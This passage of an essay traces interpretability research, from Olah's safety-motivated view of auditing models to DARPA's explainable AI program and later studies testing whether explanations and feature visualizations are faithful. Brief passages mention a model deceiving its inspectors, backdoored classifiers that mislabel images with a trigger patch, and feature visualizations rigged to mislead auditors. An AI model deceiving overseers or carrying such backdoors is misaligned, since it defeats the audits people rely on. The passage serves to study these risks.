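The fullest early account of how Olah connected this work to safety is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published in 2019 after long discussions with him. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds. Hubinger thought Olah's ideas about interpretability and safety hadn't really been recorded before. He also warned that everything in the post was his own interpretation and might not match what Olah actually believed.

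Olah replied that it described his "present views" pretty accurately. But he credited the ideas that seemed new to people in AI safety to a community loosely gathered around Distill, and added that not everyone in it shared his opinions on safety.

Hubinger lists four ways in which Olah thought interpretability could help, in Olah's order of importance:

1. Auditing. If developers find before deployment that a model has learned the wrong thing, they discard it and try again.
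2. Deliberate design. Researchers build models by understanding why they work, and rely less on trial and error.
3. Process feedback. People train a model on judgments of how it reached an answer as well as of the answer.
4. Microscopes. People use a trained model to learn about the world by looking inside it, without letting it act.

Hubinger compares auditing to a mulligan, a golfer's second try after a bad shot. He says the comparison works only as long as the model isn't actively trying to deceive its inspectors. Ideally, inspections would also start well before deployment and continue as developers build more capable systems. Olah's team at OpenAI was measuring its progress with an "auditing game", in which one researcher plants a fault in a network and another tries to find it.

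Deliberate design would change how the whole field works. Hubinger says machine learning researchers mostly try many techniques and keep whatever scores best on a benchmark. With much better tools for looking inside a model, they could work out why it succeeds, which would also help them learn where it will fail.

Olah also expected attitudes to change. If developers normally understood part of their models, the part they didn't understand might begin to alarm them. He compared this to a person who has only ever seen bridges made by piling up wood. That person wouldn't know what to worry about in a bigger bridge, but would notice something missing after watching an engineer analyze a structure properly. Hubinger presents Distill as a way to encourage this change in attitudes, since it rewarded researchers for understanding models instead of beating benchmarks.

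One objection is that people who understand their models better will also build more powerful ones sooner. According to Hubinger, Olah agreed that this was a real drawback but was willing to bet that the benefits were larger, because he thought the drawback and the benefits would arrive together. If designers who understand their models can outdo automated searches for better models, AI will advance faster, but the field will also have switched to building systems it understands. If they can't, AI won't speed up in this way, and models can still be audited.

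The bet looks weaker if researchers learn enough from a model's internals to make it more capable but not enough to make it safe. Olah thought existing trial-and-error methods were so effective that interpretability would be useful in other ways long before it could compete with them. But in 2018 he had asked researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all wanted steps they could take to improve their models. He recognized that interpretability would attract far more people once it helped to improve models, but that it would then also start to speed up AI.

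Hubinger quotes the 2018 article for only one of the four, process feedback. For microscopes, he quotes a 2015 essay by Olah. Olah put microscopes last mainly because he doubted they could compete with AI systems that act on their own.

### Reading the 2018 article in the light of 2019

Safety may have been the purpose from the start, even if the authors were discreet about it in 2018. This later history suggests so, and the paper's acknowledgments, its final sentence and Olah's earlier paper with Amodei all support that reading to some extent.

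Olah's own recollections suggest that he didn't build the interfaces mainly as a safety measure. He told 80,000 Hours that he cared about what goes on inside neural networks "for safety reasons", but also that he just wanted to understand it. He had been fascinated since he was 19 by how programs that nobody wrote could do things that nobody knew how to program. In his other interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that he didn't have a very confident view of what the safety problem was, and had often been wrong about it. Responding to Hubinger's post in 2019, he said that he was probably motivated more by aesthetics than by optimism.

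Olah was also one of seven authors. Mordvintsev's demonstrations grew out of the same line of work as DeepDream, and Satyanarayan came to the project from data visualization. Schubert put safety first in the 2019 announcement, but a year later and at a different company. I wouldn't rule out safety altogether, since the article ends with alignment. Most likely, safety was one of several reasons by the time of publication and mattered more to Olah than to the group as a whole.

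"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" has some counterpart to each of the four benefits ranked in 2019, but it gives them very different amounts of attention. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the later ranking as the article's unstated plan.

| Benefit, in the order of 2019 | Counterpart in the 2018 article |
|---|---|
| Auditing | Confidence and bias are among the opening reasons, but there is no procedure for checking a model |
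| Deliberate design | A brief hope that GoogLeNet's unusually meaningful neurons will reveal principles for designing interpretable models |
| Process feedback | A paragraph of about 260 words, with an argument and a warning |
| Microscopes | Scientific curiosity is among the opening reasons, and the authors expect that networks may learn ideas alien to people |

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" doesn't put auditing ahead of the other uses, and the table shows that this order came later. Process feedback gets the most space, but length is a poor guide to importance here, because the proposal was unfamiliar and needed an argument, while hardly anyone needs persuading that it is good to find faults.

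The order of the reasons also depends on the question asked. Hubinger had asked how interpretability could help with AGI safety, so his list could not have included plain curiosity, however much it mattered to Olah. Two years later, Olah ordered similar hopes differently for 80,000 Hours. The best outcome was now to understand powerful AI systems so completely that people could learn from them and become smarter themselves. If that proved too ambitious, researchers might at least be able to tell whether a model was being manipulative at a given moment. If that failed too, the fallback was to catch some problems some of the time, the mulligan that had come first in 2019.

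## How does this differ from the user trust that explainable AI sought?

Neither of Olah's rankings includes helping the person who receives a network's answer decide whether to accept it. DARPA built its explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, around that decision. The program and the article were both meant to make neural networks easier to understand, but DARPA wanted that understanding to improve people's decisions. The experiments that have tested this since 2018 are fairly discouraging.

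### The user DARPA had in mind

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that launched the program, names the end user as its target and gives an intelligence analyst as an example. An algorithm searches video and other data and recommends activity for further investigation. It often raises false alarms, and it can become less reliable as the data change. The analyst has to choose which recommendations to pursue and which to report as evidence. She is in much the same position as the clerk at the animal shelter, but her mistakes have more serious consequences.

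DARPA wanted such users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Trust can be too high or too low to be appropriate. An analyst who accepts every recommendation passes on all the algorithm's false alarms, while one who ignores it loses everything it got right. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) calls these two failures overtrust and undertrust and argues that both should be prevented. By that standard, a good explanation will sometimes make a user trust the system less, so it would be unfair to describe the program as an effort to make people comfortable with AI.

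DARPA suggested three technical strategies and left room for others. Researchers could modify deep networks so that what they learn is easier to explain. They could use a different kind of model with a more readable structure, such as a short list of rules. Or they could treat a finished model as a black box and experiment with its inputs and outputs to infer a simpler model that behaves roughly the same way. DARPA expected a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, since the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were often the hardest to explain.

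### How DARPA planned to measure an explanation

Gunning and Aha described the plan in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019). Gunning had managed the program from the start, and Aha worked at the Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated the results. They wrote that measuring a model's explainability automatically would be convenient, but that the real test was how much its explanations helped people, which required psychological experiments. The table applies the program's five groups of measures to the animal shelter.

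| Measure | What evaluators would ask | At the shelter |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Does the user rate the explanation as clear and useful? | The clerk likes the explanations |
| Mental model | Can the user predict what the system will do, and name its strengths and weaknesses? | She can guess which label the next dog will get |
| Task performance | Does the user make better decisions? | She records more breeds correctly |
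| Trust | Does the user rely on the system when that is appropriate? | She accepts right labels and doubts wrong ones |
| Correctability | Can the user identify and correct the system's errors? | She can stop it from mistaking snow for a husky |

DARPA marked the last group "extra credit". In the 2016 call, it had explained that most machine learning techniques of the time would not be able to let users correct a system's mistakes. The label therefore reflects how hard the problem was, and DARPA still hoped for progress on it. But the program could succeed without error correction, which is the main reason for the person responsible for the shelter's classifier to look inside it.

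A team of psychologists supplied a theory of how the other measures fit together. According to Gunning and Aha, an explanation shapes the user's mental model of the system, which then affects how well the user performs the task, and the whole experience leads to appropriate or inappropriate trust. Each step could fail. For example, the clerk might enjoy an explanation that taught her nothing, or learn how the classifier works and still not notice when it was wrong.

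Eleven other teams built systems to test. Their experiments were to compare people using the same system with full explanations, partial explanations or none, so that any difference would come from the explanations. Another group would use a state-of-the-art system without explanations, to show whether making a model explainable had reduced its accuracy too much. DARPA had recognized from the beginning that explanations might make users perform worse.

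### An explanation that lowered trust

DARPA's example of the black-box strategy was LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method and tested how it affected people's trust.

To explain why a classifier labeled a photograph "wolf", LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels. It grays out a random selection of patches, runs the classifier on the altered picture, and repeats this many times. It then looks for a simple formula g that predicts the results by giving each patch a weight and adding up the weights of the patches that are still visible. The best weights are those that minimize

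Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum covers all the altered pictures z. For each one, f(z) is the probability that the classifier gave to "wolf", g(z) is the formula's prediction, and π(z) is larger the more closely z resembles the original. LIME gives only a few patches a nonzero weight, so that a person can take in the result. If the patches with the largest weights show snow, the snow contributed most to the label.

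Like a saliency map, LIME shows only which parts of the picture mattered. It was also slow in 2016, taking about ten minutes to explain one prediction by Google's Inception network, far longer than the clerk has.

For their best-known experiment, the three researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right, but in the other two the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told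 the animals apart. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations lowered students' trust in a bad model, as appropriate trust requires. But no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some students might have thought of the snow anyway when they heard the questions again. The experiment also didn't include a good classifier, so the results would have looked the same if explanations made people more suspicious of every model.

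The students' task was also different from the analyst's. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it, and the students were asked about the second. None of them had to decide whether a particular animal was a wolf, and all of them knew enough about machine learning to recognize a misleading pattern in the training data, so they were closer to the person responsible for the shelter's classifier than to the shelter's clerk.

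Trust in a network and trust in one of its labels can diverge widely. For example, the Inception network labeled an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", and LIME highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this would increase trust in the network even though the label was wrong, because the mistake was reasonable. That makes sense for someone deciding whether to deploy the network, but a user who needs to know what kind of guitar it is should trust that label less.

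LIME also helped people without technical training judge models. In another experiment, two programs sorted online messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One relied partly on words that only happened to match a topic in that collection, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost always in those about atheism. It scored 94.0% on test messages from the same collection but only 57.3% on other web pages. The other program, trained after the researchers removed many such words, scored 88.6% on the test messages and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone who went by the test-message scores would have chosen the wrong program. Crowd workers who saw explanations of a few predictions from each program were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world.

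In a further experiment, crowd workers repaired the worse program by marking words in its explanations that seemed irrelevant to religion. The researchers then retrained it without those words. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work in all, and accuracy rose on web pages the workers had never seen. DARPA's extra credit was for this kind of correction, and the workers managed it without knowing anything about machine learning. It helped that single words are easy to understand. To do the same with a channel in GoogLeNet, someone would first have to work out what it detects.

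### Four differences from the article

| | DARPA's program | *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* |
|---|---|---|
| Who looks | An end user who knows the subject but not machine learning | Whoever operates the interface, with no particular job in mind |
| What people should be able to trust | The system's decisions, to the right degree | The interface's account of the network |
| What counts as success | People make better decisions in experiments | People understand the network better, though the authors didn't test this |
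| Whether hidden layers matter | They are optional | They are essential |

Like "The Building Blocks of Interpretability", explainable AI needs displays that people can trust, because a user can't rely on an explanation that misrepresents the model. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations were faithful by using models simple enough for them to know which words each prediction depended on, and LIME found more than 90% of those words. But for DARPA's user, a faithful explanation is only a means to a better decision, while in the article it was the goal.

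DARPA had the stricter standard of success, because an experiment can show whether an analyst makes better decisions with explanations. "Understanding a network" is much harder to test, and "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" did not try. DARPA asked its teams to propose measures along with their systems, so it was possible to do both at once, even though one could argue that it is too early to measure an interface when it has just been invented.

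The deepest difference is whether an explanation needs to cover a network's hidden layers. Gunning and Aha recall that early AI programs could print out the logical steps they had followed, but users still found this insufficient. Gunning and Aha conclude that a summary of a system's inner workings doesn't necessarily explain anything to the person using it. DARPA therefore called its program "explainable" rather than "interpretable" AI, to stress that explanations should suit the people who receive them. A good explanation for a user might leave out the inner workings altogether. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, which Turek presented for DARPA in 2021, includes a project from the program that explained a diagnosis of collapsed lung by showing radiologists similar scans with and without the condition.

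"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" set out to explain how GoogLeNet arrives at a label such as "Labrador retriever", so it could not leave out the hidden layers. Similar photographs may help a user decide whether the label is right, but they don't show how the network arrived at it.

### What the two had in common

DARPA thought breakthroughs were more likely to come from "the right combination of machine learning and HCI" (human-computer interaction). It wanted the two research communities to talk to each other and teams to design the model and its interface together. It also asked for interfaces that let users "drill down" into an explanation. Less than two years later, Olah and Satyanarayan made nearly the same case to the same two communities, and their interfaces let readers drill down by clicking.

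DARPA listed earlier work on visualizing the layers of image networks among the small steps already taken toward explainability. It preferred new kinds of model but said a well-designed interface might also explain existing ones. A project like "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" could probably have joined the program if its researchers had been willing to test it on end users. Otherwise it would have been a poor fit, because DARPA said it was less interested in visual analytics for its own sake than in explaining models to the people who depend on them.

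"The Building Blocks of Interpretability", like DARPA's program, also aimed to help people foresee what a system would do. Foresight matters most to DARPA's other main example of an end user, the test operator of a new autonomous system. After trying out a drone, for example, the operator has to decide how and when to use it in later missions, perhaps in conditions its designers never planned for. This is close to auditing, because the operator judges the whole system instead of a single decision, and does so before anyone relies on it. But the operator's usual remedy is to keep the drone out of certain missions, whereas someone overseeing a model might have its developers retrain it.

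By 2021 the program, though designed for end users, had moved further in this direction. Turek listed developers and regulators among its users as well as soldiers and doctors, and one of his examples was a tool for auditing classifiers for sabotage. An attacker can tamper with a classifier's training so that it mislabels pictures containing a certain pattern, such as a colored patch, but otherwise works normally. A team at Carnegie Mellon University built the tool, which lets a person search for such patterns and test them. As of September 2020, a person using it did better than the existing automated systems alone.

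### Did explanations lead to better decisions?

By the end of the program, about 12,700 people had taken part in its user studies, according to Turek. About 10,800 did so on their own, often online, and researchers guided the other 1,900. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Turek also reported that explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. None of these lessons identifies a kind of explanation that works in general, and his slides don't show how large the benefits were.

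The first of these findings is about satisfaction, the easiest of DARPA's measures to meet. Two large studies from outside the program show why satisfaction can't replace the other measures.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The model added up values for an apartment's features, such as $350,000 for each bathroom. Some participants saw this arithmetic, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others. The researchers chose apartments for which all versions gave nearly the same predictions, so only the presentation could make a difference.

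People who saw how the two-feature model calculated its predictions were best at guessing what it would predict. In DARPA's terms, they had a better mental model. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, even though most would have done better by copying the model's price.

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers invented it because the model would count the extra bathrooms at full value and set the price far too high. People who could see that the model added $350,000 per bathroom corrected the price less than people who saw no arithmetic, though one would expect the figure to help them spot the problem. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment with prices at a tenth of the original level.

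Two further experiments suggest that the participants had too much to look at. In one, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its arithmetic were better at correcting its mistakes than participants in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants read a note that the apartment was unusual, and the harm from showing the arithmetic almost disappeared. The numbers had apparently distracted people from the apartment itself. If eight numbers can do this, the concern in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" about showing 528 channels was reasonable.

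The study also distinguishes predicting a model's output from knowing when to overrule it, two abilities that DARPA and "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" each aimed to improve at the same time. Knowing when to overrule a model also requires attention to the case at hand and knowledge of the world, in this case that buyers won't pay extra for three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, began with a problem in earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations: the AI was usually much better at the task than the people were. In one study, people could identify fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% of the time with help from an AI that explained itself, but the AI alone scored 87.0%. People had improved by following the AI more often, and they would have improved even more by always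 following it.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could catch some of the other's mistakes. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. Many of the explanations for the reviews came from LIME, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the answer.

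On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding an explanation gave 88%, which was not a significant difference, and explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations therefore helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were easy to see.

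Suppose, for example, that the shelter takes in 100 dogs of two breeds and the classifier labels 80 of them correctly. When the clerk rejects a label, she records the other breed.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels she accepts, out of 80 | 70 | 74 |
| Wrong labels she accepts, out of 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Labels she accepts in total | 78 | 86 |
| Dogs she records correctly | 70 + 12 = 82 | 74 + 8 = 82 |

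If the shelter measured trust by how often she accepts a label, the explanations would seem to have worked. But her records are no better than before, and her trust has increased without becoming more appropriate.

She might well be happier with the classifier, too. Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that one of them had prepared by hand, which included evidence against the AI's answer when it was unsure. With these, 70% of the people judging beer reviews found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but they weren't significantly more accurate. Showing evidence on both sides did make people agree less with the AI when it was unsure, which is a step toward appropriate trust, though doubting an answer helps only if the person can then find a better one.

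More recent work has not changed this picture much. In a meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) found that people performed better on average with an AI that explained itself than with no help, but that the explanations added little to the benefit of the AI's answers alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so even this small benefit may be an overestimate. The type of explanation made no significant difference across studies, which is evidence against the idea that the field has just been using the wrong type.

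An average can hide situations in which explanations work well. Spillner and colleagues point out that in some studies people see the AI's suggestion at once, while in others they have to make their own decision first. The apartment experiments suggest that this matters, since people who had already thought about an apartment were better at correcting the model. Studies also differ in how they measure trust, which may partly explain why Turek reported that explanations help most when the AI is wrong, while Bansal and colleagues found the opposite on two of their three tasks.

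"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" contains no promise to improve decisions about single cases, so these results don't refute it. But they make it hard to justify the 2018 interfaces as a tool for end users. Participants spent about 17 seconds on each review, and a grid of pictures of what neurons detect takes far longer to read than highlighted words. Results were more encouraging when people judged a whole model, as with the students who noticed the snow and the crowd workers who chose between two programs. They could compare several explanations and look for a pattern without needing to know whether any particular answer was right.

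## Can the interfaces themselves be trusted?

People who judge a whole model by its explanations need those explanations to describe the model correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues could check LIME against simple models whose workings they knew, but nobody knows the workings of GoogLeNet's hidden layers well enough to check explanations of them in the same way.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* lists, near its end, the conditions its interfaces must meet to be trusted. A neuron has to keep roughly the same meaning from one photograph to the next, and its picture has to show that meaning accurately. Attribution has to make sense as an idea, and the available methods have to be reliable enough. Otherwise an interface could offer a floppy ear as a clear explanation for the label "Labrador retriever" when the network reached that label in a largely different way.

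### Does a neuron have one meaning?

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" based its evidence on this point mostly on its authors' earlier work on GoogLeNet, in which they had checked neurons in several ways. They generated pictures that excited a neuron without using a second model of natural images, so that whatever appeared had to come from the neuron. They also looked at photographs that excited the neuron to different degrees, and generated varied pictures for it to see whether these had a common theme. Many neurons seemed to correspond to meaningful ideas, but the 2018 article doesn't give the share that did, and its authors judged what counted as meaningful.

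Some neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, such as cats and cars. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" calls these neurons "poly-semantic". If a semantic dictionary has only one picture for such a neuron, it may show a cat when the network has detected a car. The paper suggests showing several pictures for these neurons, or building the dictionary from combinations of neurons with cleaner meanings.

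Finding the right combinations of neurons is difficult. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), Dey, Taylor and colleagues built an artificial layer of 28 edge detectors that differed in three known ways: the angle of the edges, their spacing, and which side was dark. They tried to recover these properties from the activations with four standard techniques. Non-negative matrix factorization, which the 2018 article used to group neurons, recovered none of them. Independent component analysis, which allows negative values, recovered all three. Dey and colleagues suspected that non-negative matrix factorization failed because it doesn't allow negative values. It may do better in the 2018 article, where the groups only have to describe one photograph, than in their test, which looked for properties that hold across many images. Still, the result is a reason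 not to rely on the impression, reported in the 2018 article, that its groups were more meaningful.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" also argues that people can benefit from thinking of a feature as a detector even if it isn't a flawless one, and that it can be interesting to notice when it misfires. This reply is reasonable, because if a floppy-ear detector also fires at a folded brown scarf, an overseer can use that to explain why the network called the scarf a dog. But she can recognize a misfire only if she already knows what the detector normally responds to, so she still needs the picture to be accurate.

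### Dividing the credit between two neurons

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" expressed more concern about attribution. It acknowledged recent evidence that many attribution methods were unreliable, and raised the possibility that the idea itself was flawed, since an output can depend on how its inputs interact.

Multiplying activation by gradient can produce attributions that don't add up to the score they are supposed to explain. Suppose a is the activation of an ear detector, b is the activation of a snout detector, and the score for "dog" is y = ab, so the score is zero unless both detectors are active. If a and b are both 1, then y is 1. The slope of y with respect to a is b, and the slope with respect to b is a, so both slopes are also 1. Activation times gradient therefore gives 1 to the ear and 1 to the snout, for a total of 2, which is twice the actual score.

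The table compares this with a network that simply adds the evidence.

| With a = b = 1 | y = a + b | y = ab |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 |
| Attribution to the ear | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution to the snout | 1 | 1 |
| Score with the ear silenced | 1 | 0 |

An interface that displays only the attributions would look the same for both networks, even though just one of them would still detect some evidence of a dog if the ear were removed.

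One way to try to divide the credit is to start both activations at 0, raise them to 1, and record how much the score rises with each. If the ear's activation rises first, the score stays at 0 because the snout's is still 0. The score then rises to 1 with the snout's activation, so the snout gets all the credit. In the opposite order the ear gets all of it, and if the two rise together they get half each. This kind of attribution is path-dependent, meaning that the result depends on the route taken as well as on the start and end, and nothing in the network makes any one route correct.

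"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" gives two replies. One is that path-dependence isn't a concern between adjacent layers, because the relationship there is simple and "essentially linear". This is exactly right for the weighted sum inside a neuron, where each input contributes its activation times its weight, regardless of order. It is less reliable once the neuron replaces negative sums with zero. A neuron that computes max(0, a + b − 1) outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 if either is missing, just like the product, and activation times gradient again credits each input with 1. The reply therefore holds best for neurons that fire strongly enough to stay active after losing one input.

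Their other reply concerned layers further apart. In their experience, attribution from high-level features to the output was much more consistent than attribution from pixels, and they believed that path-dependence didn't dominate the results. They reported no measurement of this, but it is plausible because fewer steps separate a late layer from the output, so fewer interactions can build up. They also suggested that an interface could show how path-dependent each attribution is. In the example, it would show that the ear's share could be anything from 0 to 1.

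Without such a warning, readers are likely to infer the mechanism themselves. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) points out that a saliency map is not, strictly speaking, a complete explanation. The viewer adds "the model made this prediction because it focused on this part", usually without noticing. Someone who sees equal credit for an ear and a snout can just as easily add "either would have been enough", which is false for the product.

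### Can people use the pictures to predict a neuron?

It is easier to test whether a picture shows what a neuron responds to. Someone who has understood a channel from its picture should be able to predict which new photographs will excite it. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) gave ten participants this task for channels throughout GoogLeNet. Participants saw reference images that excited a channel very strongly or hardly at all, then chose which of two new photographs excited it strongly. The reference images were feature visualizations in some trials and ordinary photographs from the network's test collection in others.

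Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualizations, compared with 50% for guessing, so the pictures evidently contain real information about the channels. But participants reached 92% with photographs, which the researchers had meant as a simple baseline. They also answered almost four seconds faster with photographs and were more often highly confident when they were right.

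Participants also did better with photographs than with feature visualizations in a second experiment, which had 23 people. In a condition closer to a semantic dictionary, they saw just one image that strongly activated each channel, and they answered correctly about 65% of the time with a feature visualization and 73% with a photograph. A reader of the 2018 interfaces who relies on a single small picture of each channel probably trusts it too much, although she can often look at other evidence.

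Borowski and colleagues argued that predicting responses to photographs is the right test because people want to know how a network handles natural images, though one could object that this gives other photographs an unfair advantage as explanations. They also checked whether researchers had been publishing only their best pictures. Participants did slightly better on channels chosen for being easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference wasn't significant, which is fairly reassuring about the article's demonstrations.

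"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" favored optimized pictures because, it argued, photographs can't separate a feature from its usual surroundings. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering part of the scene. They placed the patch where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to say which copy still activated the channel more. If optimized pictures isolate the cause, people who had seen them should have known which part of the photograph mattered.

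The researchers recruited 323 people online and divided them among five conditions. Those who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, presumably because they could guess that covering the main object would matter. A simple rule of choosing the copy with the main object uncovered would have scored about 63%. Feature visualizations raised participants' accuracy to about 68%. Photographs, a mixture of the two, and photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch gave 66% to 67%. The differences between these and feature visualizations were not significant, so the supposed advantage of feature visualizations didn't appear in this test. The patches had a fixed size and shape, so they couldn't always separate an eye from the face around it, and a finer test might favor feature visualizations.

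These results count more against how the interfaces depict neurons than against their design. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" notes that a semantic dictionary could depict its neurons by other methods, and photographs would fit into the same rows. But photographs are examples, which Zhang and colleagues rank as the type of explanation with the least explanatory power, below attribution and descriptions of hidden neurons.

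### Newer networks and weaker responses

GoogLeNet was a favorable case. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the prediction task with nine networks, from GoogLeNet to one with 89 million parameters. They tested 767 channels and similar units and collected more than 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks. None of the other networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, including the larger and more accurate ones, and photographs helped more than feature visualizations for all nine. Part of the difference between networks may come from the visualization method, which researchers had tuned mainly on GoogLeNet.

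In all these prediction experiments, the photographs to choose between came from the extremes of a channel's range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder by replacing the most strongly activating photographs with ones from about the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply even with photographs as references, and with feature visualizations it fell close to chance. This result matters more to readers of a semantic dictionary than the earlier ones do.

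A channel often fires moderately in an ordinary photograph. The dictionary shows the same picture for that response as for the strongest one, with only a smaller number beside it. If the result carries over to GoogLeNet, which wasn't one of the two networks tested, a reader who sees "floppy ear" next to a moderate activation knows much less than she thinks about what the network detected there.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this. A feature visualization is made by searching for the input that maximizes a function, and knowing where the maximum is reveals very little about the rest of the function. Suppose two neurons respond to the same property of an image, measured from 0 to 1, and both responses are lowest at 0 and highest at 1. One might rise in a straight line, so that an image with 0.9 of the property gets 90% of the maximum response. The other might stay near zero until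 0.99 and then rise sharply. The feature visualizations for the two neurons would be identical.

Robert Geirhos and his co-authors turned this into a series of proofs in *Don't trust your eyes*. They imagined a user who has perfect pictures of the inputs that excite a unit most and least, and who knows both activations. If she knows only that the unit belongs to a neural network, her safest prediction for a new image is halfway between the two activations, which could be off by half the unit's range. She can't even tell whether the true value is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Full guarantees were possible only for very simple functions, such as a linear function of one input.

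These are worst-case results, and trained networks aren't the worst case. The people in the experiments also did better than chance. The proofs rule out a guarantee that the pictures can be trusted, so experiments are needed to find out how useful they are for a particular network.

### Does the network process the pictures like photographs?

Geirhos and his colleagues also ran a check that needs no human participants. They fed the feature visualization for one of GoogLeNet's labels back into the network and recorded the activations in every layer. If the visualization for "cat" shows which features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in each layer as photographs of cats do. They scored the similarity so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs with the same label, and 0 meant no more similar than photographs with different labels.

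The score was close to zero through about the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the picture of a cat had no more in common with photographs of cats than with photographs of airplanes or pizza. The network did classify the picture as a cat, but largely through different processing from what it uses for photographs of real cats.

The researchers chose labels for this check because everyone knows what a label's neuron is supposed to detect. The 2018 interfaces mostly use pictures of channels in hidden layers, for which the result might be better or worse. Still, the check used GoogLeNet, the same network as the article, and nobody had tampered with it. The same team showed separately that someone who controls a network can make its pictures misleading while hardly changing its behavior, so outside auditors shouldn't rely on them.

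*Don't trust your eyes* recommends using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a conclusion about it, and always combining it with other evidence such as photographs. That advice fits the 2018 article quite well, since it presented its interfaces as speculative.

### More recognizable pictures

Researchers have kept working on the pictures. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) collects real images, or cropped parts of them, to which a neuron responds strongly, and records how the activations in several layers are distributed. It then adjusts a new picture until the activations it produces follow a similar distribution. The older method tried to excite the neuron as much as possible, and often produced pictures crowded with dozens of copies of the same ear. The new method avoids such pictures because they would produce far more high activations than any real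 photograph does.

The resulting pictures are much easier to recognize. Görgün and colleagues made pictures for the labels of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and classified them with a separate network. It labeled 67% of the new pictures correctly, compared with 7% of those made with the 2017 method and 69% of real photographs. In a study, 58 people rated the new pictures higher than the older ones, and when given no hints, they described the new pictures in terms closer to the correct label.

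However, people who recognize a picture can't necessarily predict how the neuron will behave. A picture matched to real images can also include whatever usually accompanies the feature, such as grass behind an animal. For hidden neurons, the program therefore uses an attribution method to estimate which activations matter to the neuron and gives the rest less weight. The picture's accuracy then depends partly on the attribution's, so the two worries of 2018 are no longer separate. The new pictures would probably also do better on the check that compares activations layer by layer, but they were optimized for something very similar, so a good score would be weaker evidence. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that the field still has no agreed measures for judging such pictures.

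### Checking an explanation by intervening

Work on language models has put more emphasis on testing explanations by changing the network. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which used "attribution graphs" to trace how features inside one of the company's models contribute to one another and to the next word. These graphs are distant descendants of the article's diagrams of attribution between layers. The researchers drew them from a more readable stand-in for the model, so they had to check the graphs against the original model.

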